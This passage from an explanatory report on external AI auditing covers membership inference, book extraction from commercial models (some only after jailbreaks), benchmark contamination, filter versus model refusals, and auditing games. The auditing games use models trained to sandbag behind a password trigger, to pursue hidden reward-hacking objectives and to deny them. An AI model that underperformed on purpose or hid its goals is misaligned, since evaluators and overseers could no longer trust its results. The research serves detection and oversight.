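Jebreel and colleagues, who reviewed tests on classifiers rather than language models, think a flag should be right at least 95% of the time before anyone relies on it. If 1 in 1,000 candidates is a member and the catch rate is the same 5%, meeting that standard would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 380,000. To demonstrate this with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to test more than a million documents known to be absent from the training data and get no false alarms. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership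 Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop in practice. In its weakest cases, which also involved classifiers, only 25% to 50% of a strong test's flags were right.

Membership inference also works only on documents the auditor already has, and better statistics would not remove this limit. It could not have found the CVs in CommonPool, because nobody knew whose CVs to test.

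### Text that a model reproduces word for word

A model sometimes repeats a long passage from its training data, which is much stronger evidence that the passage was in the data than a low loss on it. Even if a model that had never seen the passage could guess each next token correctly half the time, which is generous, it would produce 50 correct tokens in a row only about once in 10<sup>15</sup> attempts. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, as the field's minimum for claiming that a model memorised a text.

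In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce the text of books. In August and September 2025, using only black-box access, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 the opening of a book and asked each model to continue, then kept asking for more. Gemini and Grok complied, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak.

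Claude produced four books almost in full, two of them still in copyright. GPT-4.1 produced little beyond a first chapter before it refused to continue. Most of the experiments recovered no more than a tenth of a book. As a control, the researchers also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The procedure produced no matches with this book, which the models could not have seen.

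If the prompt did not contain the passage and the model had no search tool, a match of that length establishes that the model trained on the text or a copy of it, but not where the company got the text. A famous paragraph could have come from a review or a page of quotations, though scattered quotations are a poor explanation when a model reproduces an entire novel.

Shorter matches are much weaker evidence that a model was trained on a book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then tested them on 81 books left out of the fine-tuning. Its main measure is the share of a book's words covered by matches of five words or more, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper argues that this inflates the result. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear by chance in 30,000 generated texts, and the prompts contained detailed summaries that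 might have revealed some of the wording. The study also lacked a control with books the models could not have seen.

Cooper co-wrote the rival study of commercial models, but the criticism is sound because, without a control, nobody can tell how many of the short matches are coincidences. Cooper accepts the criticized study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, and agrees that fine-tuning can make a model produce text that it otherwise does not produce.

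Courts have begun to weigh such evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that judges in two American cases on AI training and copyright found that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial reproduction of their work. A German court, in a ruling under appeal, held that both the output and the copy stored in the model could infringe copyright. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that people who cite this research in lawsuits do not always check whether the evidence came from a valid procedure.

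### Why silence proves nothing

A document may have been in a model's training data even if the model does not reproduce it. Models memorise only some of their training data, and a researcher may need many attempts to recover even that. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that for many works, a model may produce hundreds of non-matching outputs for each exact 50-token match.

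Hayes and colleagues knew what their models had trained on, so they could check this directly. They estimated how hard it would be to make the model repeat each of the 713 members that their test had correctly flagged. The easiest one would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An outsider who tried each document a few hundred times would have found none of them.

The system around the model may also withhold text that the model has memorised. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later fulfilled the identical one. Gemini at times returned an empty reply with a link to a page about its safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. A researcher cannot tell from a refusal or an empty reply whether the next page of the book was in the training data.

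Safety researchers can sometimes show that a company trained on a dangerous text by getting the model to reproduce it, but they can't use this method to confirm that the company removed all such texts. The easiest texts to recover tend to be famous ones that appear many times in the data. A forum post with instructions for making a toxic gas that appears only once would probably leave no recoverable wording, and a well-trained model would refuse to repeat it anyway.

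### Test questions in the training data

Training on test problems can inflate a model's score, which is one of the more practical reasons to care what it trained on. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of it and recommended that developers stop relying on it. For some tasks, leading models, including those of OpenAI's competitors, could reproduce the original human-written fix or details of the problem statement, which indicates that they had been trained on that material.

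The audit also found a fault unrelated to training data. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. These tests lower scores by penalising models that solve a problem in their own way, but remembering the original fix can raise a model's score by letting it pass them. A rising score might therefore partly reflect better memory, and the score alone would not show how much.

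OpenAI was able to use this method on its competitors' models from outside, so any researcher with an API account can use it too. However, like all reproduction evidence, it can show that a model saw some of the problems but cannot show that it did not see the others.

Researchers now often run a simpler check before they trust their results. *Priced Guidance* (2026), a study of whether models can propose future research ideas, gave five models the titles of published papers and asked what each paper did and found. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers dropped any paper on which at least one of the five scored 80 or more. This removes papers that a model can describe well from the title, but a model could still have been trained on one of the remaining papers and learned its idea without connecting it to the title.

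*PaperScorer* (2026) asked models to predict which papers a conference had accepted. It distinguished recognising a paper from recalling the decision on it, which such checks can confuse. GPT-5.5 recognised a substantial fraction of the papers but did not recall the decisions, and the researchers concluded that memory did not explain its accuracy. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because they only needed to know whether the decisions were in the training data and the model could recall them. Their conclusion still depends on the model's answers reflecting what it has memorised.

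The safest approach is to test a model on questions written after it was trained, as OpenAI did after its doubts about ExploitBench. Evaluators have to keep replacing these questions, since each new model may have trained on the last set.

### What the law makes companies publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. In its form, the European Commission asks developers to name the main public datasets, describe private and licensed data, and say whether they used customers' data or text generated by other models. For web crawling, it asks larger companies to cover the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content each supplied, and OpenAI answered this request with categories.

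A list of the main domains would let a researcher see whether a notorious forum was among them and then read the forum. But the list would not show which pages survived the company's filters. It would also leave out 90% of the domains, so someone who wanted to plant 250 poisoned documents could put them on a small, unlisted site.

The Act also requires technical documentation. Harrington and Vermeulen explain that it must list the datasets and describe them and how the developer processed them. An outsider would learn more from this documentation, but it is for regulators rather than the public.

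AB 2013, the California law that xAI is fighting in court, applies to developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use. Their summaries of the datasets must say:

- where they came from or who owns them, and roughly how many items they contain
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the company bought or licensed them
- when the company collected them, how it cleaned them and whether it used synthetic data

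A company can comply by stating that its data includes personal information. Almost any large collection of web text does, and readers of such a statement would not have learned about the passports and birth certificates that Hong and colleagues found.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The questions range from the data and computing power used to build a model to how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

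IBM was also the only company that gave outside researchers enough detail to reproduce its training data and let third parties such as auditors access it. So an established company can do this, although IBM's models are not among the most capable and its rivals may have more to lose by doing the same. The index measures how much a company discloses about what it did, not how good its data is. A high score means that outsiders have more information, which they still need to check.

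Only IBM's arrangement would let a reader search for a given kind of content. A reader could learn that Astra trained on web pages, but not whether any of them were about mixing bleach and ammonia. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more would not fully solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and others need an expert to interpret. They would rather give auditors private access and publish the conclusions.

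### Searching the data under a court order

Lawsuits have given a few outsiders the access that researchers lack. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they had trained models on its articles without permission. During the exchange of evidence before trial, OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the Times and other newspapers search its training data for their clients' work. For the search, OpenAI provided two virtual machines, which are separate working environments on a shared computer system.

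By November 2024, the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data. Then OpenAI's engineers erased the programs and results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had ended up. The newspapers told the court they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

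The episode shows that an inspection depends heavily on the company, even when the company has to cooperate. The newspapers' lawyers argued that OpenAI was in the best position to search its own data and asked it to do so. That search would have been faster, but the newspapers would have had to trust the result.

The conditions in a separate lawsuit by book authors were stricter. OpenAI made its training data available at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. Visitors had to sign a confidentiality agreement and could not bring recording devices. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

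These arrangements resemble the reading rooms that companies could offer auditors, but the newspapers were looking only for their own articles and had no reason to search for dangerous instructions or planted documents. Court orders on confidential evidence also generally forbid the parties to use it outside the case, so a safety researcher hired as an expert could not publish a study of what else the data contained.

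In a lawsuit, the public learns what the two sides put in open filings or the judge puts in a ruling, and either side can ask the court to seal confidential material. These documents sometimes still reveal a lot. In a case authors brought against Anthropic, the judge's June 2025 ruling revealed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books.

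## Telling a filter's block from a model's refusal

When a chatbot answers the question about cleaning products with "Sorry, I can't help with that", a researcher may want to know why. Longpre and colleagues name three possibilities: a moderation filter caught the request, the model declined it, or the interface cut off an answer the model had already written. The user can get the same apology in all three cases.

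Sending the system thousands of requests gives a good estimate of how often it withholds an answer, but not of how often the filter and the model each do so.

### Three systems with the same score

Suppose a researcher sends a system 1,000 harmful requests. The input filter blocks a share a of them. The model refuses a share r of those that reach it, and the output filter blocks a share b of the answers the model then writes. A harmful answer reaches the user only if it gets past all three, so the share that the system visibly withholds is

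1 − (1 − a)(1 − r)(1 − b).

The researcher has one measurement and three unknowns, and very different systems can give the same result:

| Of 1,000 harmful requests | System A: a = 0.9, r = 0, b = 0.5 | System B: a = 0, r = 0.95, b = 0 | System C: a = 0.5, r = 0.8, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter blocks | 900 | 0 | 500 |
| Model refuses | 0 | 950 | 400 |
| Output filter blocks | 50 | 0 | 50 |
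| Harmful answers that reach the user | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful answers from the model without filters | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |

All three systems withhold answers to 95% of harmful requests. But without its filters, the model in System A would answer every harmful request, while the model in System B would answer 5%.

The difference matters to whoever has to fix the system. Suppose teachers complain that they can't get an answer to the harmless version of the cleaning question. If an input filter is blocking them, the company can change the filter's threshold fairly quickly. If the model is refusing, the company may have to retrain it and then check that it hasn't become more willing to answer dangerous questions.

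The distinction also matters for other products built on the same model, because they may not include the filters. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, customers of its Azure cloud service can adjust the filters on OpenAI's models, with separate settings for prompts and answers. A customer who loosened System A's filters could end up with a very dangerous product, and could not have foreseen this from the original product's 95% score. System B does not carry this risk because it has no filters.

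The last row of the table depends on the assumption that the model would treat the blocked requests like the ones that reached it. In practice, filters and models tend to react to the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that safety monitors were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request the model refused as one it answered. So the model in System A might have refused many of the 900 blocked requests. Even someone who knew a, r and b exactly would have to send those requests to the model without the filter to find out.

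### When a harmful answer gets through

If the system gives someone instructions for making a toxic gas, every safeguard failed in one sense, since any of them could have stopped the answer. But an outsider doesn't know which safeguards were there. The company may not use an input filter in that product, or its filter may have scored the request just below the threshold for blocking it.

A filter can also be set to detect harmful content without blocking it, as in the "annotate" mode that Microsoft offers for some optional filters. The model's response to the same request can vary as well. It might refuse 99 times in 100, and the researcher might have seen the one time it complied.

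The harmful text would be the same under each explanation, but each calls for a different fix: adding a filter, lowering a threshold, switching a filter from reporting to blocking, or training the model further.

Repeating the request helps a little. If the system refuses 99 more times, each time in slightly different words, its first answer could plausibly be due to chance in the model's choice of tokens. If it answers every time, the researcher can rule out a rare slip but still can't tell whether a filter was running. Repeated dangerous requests could also lead the company to rate the account as higher risk and treat it more cautiously, and the later tests would then no longer measure the system that gave the first answer.

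### What the APIs report

An API can return information that never appears in the text of a reply. Anthropic marks some blocks explicitly. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases:

- A safety classifier stops the request or the answer. The response includes a stop reason, a short code for why the text ended, which reads "refusal".
- The request fails a check on the input or on copyright. The API returns an error with the code 400, which normally means a bad request.
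- The model itself declines. The refusal arrives as ordinary text, with no special code.

The code "refusal" therefore marks a filter's block, not the model's own refusals. Anthropic blurs this distinction on another documentation page, where it recommends the same code as the simplest way to detect "when the model declines a request".

A program that checks only for errors will also miss a classifier's block in Anthropic's API, because the API returns the block as a successful response. The program may then record an empty answer.

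The block often comes with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and general harms. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger four of them. For example, ordinary machine learning research can trigger the category for competing models. The category for internal reasoning could also inconvenience safety researchers, since asking the model to write out its full reasoning behind a refusal may trigger a block from a classifier.

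Some blocks have no category, and Anthropic says this is normal and permanent. The documented response doesn't include the classifier's score or its threshold. Timing gives a further clue. If a block comes partway through the text, the model had at least begun to write, but if it comes before any text, the researcher doesn't know what the model would have written.

As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests in three of the categories even when they were blocked before any output. It said these were the categories where it measured few false alarms. Cyber harm and general harms were not among them, which suggests that false alarms were more common there, although Anthropic gives no figures.

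The signal can still be available when another company sells the model. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, documents the same code for Claude Fable 5, again with a category and an explanation.

Microsoft gives more detail about its filters. A sample response from Microsoft has separate results for the prompt and the answer. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the customer can see the severity rating the filter gave the text and whether the filter blocked it. The results can also cover filters that the customer has set not to block.

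When a filter blocks something, Microsoft says the customer gets either an error or the finish reason "content_filter". Open Exam Prep's *2.4 Content Filtering in Azure OpenAI Service*, an exam guide from 2026, explains that the error means the request was blocked and the finish reason means the answer was blocked. If that is right, a researcher with an ordinary Azure account can answer much of Longpre and colleagues' question. The answer applies only to OpenAI's models as Microsoft serves them, with its own filters, and ChatGPT may behave differently. It is also less clear for an agent that fetches documents, because a filter might react to a document that appears in neither the user's request nor the final answer.

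In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-5 sometimes returned an error saying that OpenAI had "limited access to this content for safety reasons", while GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary text. OpenAI's API documentation didn't mention this error. OpenAI also offers its moderation classifier as a separate service that returns scores for several kinds of harm, so researchers can at least test it on its own.

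Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) report in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* that Google's API lets developers turn off most of Gemini's safety filters, but not a core one. They received errors when the filters blocked something.

People who use an app may see none of this, because the developer receives the codes and decides what to show. Anthropic advises developers to write friendly messages for blocked requests, or to send the request to another Claude model "instead of surfacing a refusal to the user". This makes sense for a business, but it removes the evidence a researcher would need.

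### Sorting refusals by their form

Without such codes, researchers have tried to infer the cause from the form of the refusal. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They analysed 156,486 replies and counted 3.3% as refusals, which they divided into three kinds. An error refusal is an error message in place of a reply. A canned refusal is text that appears word for word in many replies. A generated refusal is any other refusal, and they found these by having a second language model compare each reply with the person's Wikipedia page.

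Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT returned canned responses, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan occasionally did too. Every model generated some refusals.

Noels and colleagues assumed that errors and canned texts came from filters and that generated refusals came from the model's training. As a first guess this is reasonable, since a filter usually sends a fixed message while a model varies its wording. They had no independent way to check it, though, and each form could have another cause:

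| What the researcher receives | First guess | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | A filter | A badly formed request or an overloaded server |
| An empty reply | A filter that acted before the model wrote anything | A technical fault, or a filter that deleted a finished answer |
| An answer that stops halfway | A filter on the answer | A length limit or a lost connection |
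| The same apology for many different requests | A filter's fixed message | A model trained to use a stock apology |
| An apology that discusses the request | The model | A program that rewrites blocked answers |
| A normal answer | No intervention | A program that rewrote the answer, or a different model |

Stock apologies are a problem for this method because a model can also produce them itself. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied open models in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* and found that DeepSeek-R1-70B itself refused some requests. A typical refusal was "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question."

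Some replies that Noels and colleagues counted as refusals may not have been attempts to withhold anything. For example, a reply that the model had no information about the person could be true. When they asked YandexGPT about Hunter Biden in Russian, it replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to a search engine. That reply could be a filter's fixed text, a habit from training or a poor answer.

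A better way to test a guess about a filter is to turn it off and ask again. Noels and colleagues came close to this with Gemini. They compared replies collected with the adjustable filters off to replies collected with Google's default settings, and found far more errors in the second set. But the two sets came from different versions of Gemini, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filters. The extra errors probably came from the filters, since a change of model would not normally produce messages about blocked content. Any difference in generated refusals is much harder to interpret.

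The researchers labelled the replies they got under default settings "Gemini (UI)", for user interface, because people who use the app can't change its filters. But they collected these replies through the API and didn't test whether the app gave the same replies.

### Testing the filter and the model separately

Dai and colleagues had a cleaner method for OpenAI, because they could send the same text to its moderation service and to its models. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues and asked each model to repeat a page word for word. They sent the moderation service each page without that request. Through the summer of 2025, they tested the models every two weeks and the moderation service every week.

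The moderation service flagged 2.4% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. These rates are low because encyclopedia articles rarely break a company's rules. The moderation service and the models rejected different kinds of pages, which a single rate for the whole system would have hidden. Violence accounted for 81.5% of what the moderation service flagged, including a page on Joe Biden's family that described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. GPT-4.1 refused pages about American politicians most often.

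ChatGPT itself isn't available through the API, so Dai and colleagues built an imitation. They counted a page as blocked if the moderation service flagged it or the model refused it. At GPT-5's rates, the share of pages blocked would be between 2.4%, if the service flagged every page the model refused, and 3.6%, if there was no overlap.

The imitation relies on earlier research that suggested ChatGPT runs both the user's message and the model's answer through this service. OpenAI could also be using other filters or different thresholds. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the public moderation service and the models in the API, but much weaker evidence about what happens inside ChatGPT.

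With DeepSeek, it was harder to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Its API often returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which seems to come from a filter. But the error code classed the request as invalid, although Dai and colleagues had formatted it correctly. A researcher who looked only at the error code might have searched for a mistake in their own program.

Dai and colleagues also compared the reasons that models gave for refusing. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals. It gave this reason for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, which was longer than 97% of the pages, but in the repeated tests it reproduced longer pages more than 380 times. When the researchers shortened the pages that GPT-4.1 had refused as too long, it repeated some and refused others, again citing length. Length may have been the real reason for some refusals, but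 the model's explanation was not enough to establish the cause.

Consistency looks more promising as a clue, because a filter with a fixed threshold should treat the same text the same way each time. GPT-4.1 was inconsistent on 173 of the pages, refusing them in some tests and repeating them in others, while DeepSeek was inconsistent on only seven in English and three in Chinese. This fits the idea that DeepSeek relied heavily on a filter. But GPT-4.1 refused the page "History of abortion" all 100 times that Dai and colleagues sent it, so a model can also be consistent about a request it has learned to refuse.

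They also found replies in which a model appeared to comply but replaced or removed part of the text, and they left these out of the refusal rates. Anyone who counts only apologies and errors will also leave them out and so underestimate how much a system withholds.

### How to score a blocked reply

A researcher who can't tell a block from a refusal still has to score the reply. Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Harm or Humor*, when they asked models to judge whether 3,000 written jokes, 6,005 memes and 1,202 videos were harmful. The items were in English or Arabic, or used no language. Sometimes a company's API, most notably Google's for Gemini, returned an empty reply. The researchers distinguished these blocks from the models' written refusals, and counted each empty reply as a judgement that the joke was harmful.

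They called this the conservative choice because leaving out the blocked jokes would have excluded difficult cases. But the task was to recognise harmful jokes, so the model was marked correct whenever a filter blocked a harmful joke and wrong whenever it blocked a harmless one, even though the model had given neither answer.

If a filter blocks enough items, the way the researcher scores them could change the result considerably. In a test of 1,000 jokes, for example, a filter might block 100, all of them harmful, and the model might judge 720 of the other 900 correctly. The score would be 80% if the researcher leaves out the blocked jokes, 72% if each block counts as a mistake, and 82% if each block counts as an answer of "harmful".

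The rule hardly mattered in this study. The highest rate of blocked or empty replies was 0.5%, for Gemini 3 Pro on videos. Sharshar and colleagues say in the main text that stricter safeguards contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's low scores, but in an appendix they say that the blocks did not materially affect the results. The appendix is more convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro returned only 18 blocked or empty replies on memes. Even if all 18 had been replies to English memes and had counted as mistakes, they would have lowered its accuracy on English memes by less than half a percentage point, and it trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro by about five points.

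Readers can do this calculation only because Sharshar and colleagues published the number of blocked replies for each model. Other researchers could easily publish this number too, whichever scoring rule they use.

### Answers from a different model

A filter can also change which model answers. Developers who use Anthropic's API can have a blocked request sent to another Claude model, known as a fallback. They can name up to three fallbacks or let Anthropic pick one based on the category of the block. Anthropic doesn't publish the default choice for each model. For some categories it recommends no fallback, so the request stays blocked.

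Suppose a researcher is studying Claude Fable 5 through another company's app. A classifier blocks the cleaning question, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, and the app shows the answer. The researcher concludes that Fable 5 is willing to answer, though it never did. If a classifier blocked 200 of 1,000 requests and the fallback model answered 150 of those 200, a user would see only 50 requests go unanswered and would think the filter blocks far fewer requests than it does.

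After a block, Anthropic may send later messages in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour, even if they are harmless. It does this to avoid paying for an attempt that would probably be blocked again. It also warns developers that the original model may return at any time, so a long test conversation could include answers from both models.

The developer who built the app can see all of this. Each API response includes the name of the model that produced the answer, and a mark shows where a blocked request passed from one model to another. Later messages that go straight to the fallback don't have this mark, because no model declined them, but the response still includes the model's name. A researcher who uses the API should record that name for every answer instead of assuming that the requested model replied. Someone who uses an app can see the name only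 if the app shows it.

### Changes nobody announced

The model may also change between two tests. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers want continued access to a fixed version of a model. Without it, a different result may reflect a changed model, a changed filter or chance.

Dai and colleagues noticed several changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's image in the world rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no such rise. Because the researchers had tested each part separately, they could trace the change to GPT-4.1's responses rather than the moderation service. They could not determine the cause, but speculated that OpenAI might be trying out a policy on one model. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the rise represents no more than four additional refusals.

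In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two pages on abortion, which raised its refusal rate for that category from zero to 20%. GPT-4.1's rate then rose to 30%. Texas had just passed a bill on abortion medication, and Dai and colleagues wondered whether it was connected to the refusals, but they found no evidence of a link beyond the timing.

Dai and colleagues checked whether the rise might be due to chance by sending GPT-4.1 several pages 100 times each. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It never refused a comparison page about skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests, so a single request could easily have given the wrong impression of how GPT-4.1 treated it. They reasonably concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, but they had no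 comparable set of 100 attempts from before the change.

### Faults in the servers

Sometimes a model's answers change because of bugs in the systems that run it, rather than a filter or a deliberate change to the model. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had lowered the quality on purpose. In a postmortem published that September, Anthropic denied doing so and traced the problem to three such bugs.

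One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first. After a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers, this rose to 16% in the worst hour. A second bug, a configuration error, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips, and interfered with the choice of the next token.

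The three bugs overlapped in time and affected different models and servers, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Two researchers running the same test on the same day could have got different results, because the system tended to keep sending each user's requests to the same kind of server. Outsiders could document stray characters and worse answers, but finding the causes required Anthropic's code, settings and records of which server had handled each request.

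Even Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find the causes of the decline that users were reporting. The company's tests had not detected it, and its privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read.

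## Whether auditors with deeper access find more

Casper and colleagues based their argument on what deeper access would let an auditor do. Since 2025, several groups have tested whether auditors actually find more with it. They usually train a known flaw into a model and then see which auditors can find it.

### Two games with human auditors

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, published in March 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking (earning high ratings in training without doing what the raters wanted). Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data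 led to success, while the team that had only an API failed.

This result supports the case for deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and that team might have failed anyway. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show how much searching the data contributed to their success. The data may also have been unusually helpful. Sheshadri and colleagues say the game inspired them to train models on documents that describe the behaviour to be hidden. If the game's own data contained such documents, a team could have found the objective described there through a lucky search. A company's real training data is less likely to include a description of the model's flaws.

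The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look safe. A team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden "password". One of these two, Oak, did badly on hacking challenges unless the descriptions of its software tools were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The team also gave two of the other three models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

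A second team of similar size had to identify the underperformers. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the auditors thought it was that each model was an underperformer.

| Model | What it really was | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
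|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges; odd habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Normal, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Normal, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Normal; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average two and a half.

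Cedar fooled the auditors because its makers had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. Yew was a weak model, and the auditors distrusted it because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. In an earlier trial with simpler models, auditors using black-box methods had caught one of the two underperformers and raised no false alarms.

Access to activations gave the auditors the right evidence about Cedar. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to recognise deception from a model's activations, and Cedar's scores were high across many tests. But the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. They had some reason not to, since double negatives in Baobab's and Oak's answers also triggered the probes.

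Fine-tuning gave more persuasive evidence. The auditors trained each model they had time for on a single correct solution from a test, and Cedar's scores rose sharply. They ran out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking challenges, where a later experiment raised its score by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised Baobab's score on a set of science questions by 10 points, so the auditors continued to suspect Baobab, which was a normal model.

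The game did not cleanly compare access levels, because the same people worked on the same models for longer in the second phase, and no team had only black-box access. Still, a company could let auditors use the game's most useful technique without handing over the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that many companies' APIs already allowed fine-tuning.

### Automated auditors

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced human auditors with an AI agent, which can investigate the same model many times with different tools. They chose 14 behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into four models by different methods. They also trained all 56 models not to confess.

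The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The best tools were black-box. One lets the auditor write the opening words of the model's reply (prefilling). Another gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, and a third has it write the user's next message. These tools did not help on their own, partly because the agent used them badly or not at all. When a second model wrote many varied prompts for them, success rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

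These tools can work by drawing out traces of the training data. The agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers when it only chatted with the models. But when the models wrote users' messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With these messages, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. An auditor with access to the training data might have seen the pattern by reading the data, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not include a data search tool.

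The five white-box tools helped on some models and hurt on others. For models trained on documents about the behaviour, with the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger method, the agent did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with the tools than without them. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than about 2 points.

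One tool, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features that a person can interpret. With it, the agent detected hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs on one model, up from 1 with chat alone. But the agent detected it in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools.

An auditor can miss the right conclusion even when a white-box tool provides useful evidence. For one model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the autoencoder picked out features related to programming tests, yet the agent kept asking generic questions. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models often reported faults they didn't have. With that tool, the agent followed false leads and succeeded in only 22.3% of runs. The results therefore measure how well one small model used these tools, and the activations may contain much more information than it found. The auditors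 who distrusted their correct probe on Cedar had a similar problem.

An earlier study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), also found black-box methods more effective. The researchers trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model, for example, treated every user as a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Prefilling a model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" let a small auditing model discover the secret more than 90% of the time in two of three settings. Information from activations also helped, but less. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, in which case the secret isn't in its activations at that moment.

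Neither study shows that an ordinary account is enough. Someone using a chat app can't write the opening of the model's reply, and Cywiński and colleagues describe completing a half-written user message as non-standard access. A company could offer these controls without revealing the model's internals, but it would have to choose to.

### Detecting lies from text and from activations

Research on lie detectors compares the two kinds of evidence more directly, because detectors can judge the same answers from different information. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared detectors this way, and Goyal and colleagues summarise the result as a weak advantage for white-box detectors. The results of more recent studies conflict, largely because the studies tested different kinds of lies.

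*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four detectors. One was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the whole conversation, including the model's chain of thought. Another asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after its answer and examined the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The other two were activation probes.

When the researchers instructed models to lie, the probes and the probability-based detector had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers labeled honest, so guessing scores 0.5. On models trained to lie, the same detectors fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, while the judge scored 0.82.

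Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the judge had an unfair advantage. To be sure that a model was lying and not mistaken, they kept only lies where its chain of thought showed what it believed, so a judge that reads the chain of thought will do well on them. Many outsiders could not use such a judge, because they never see the full chain of thought.

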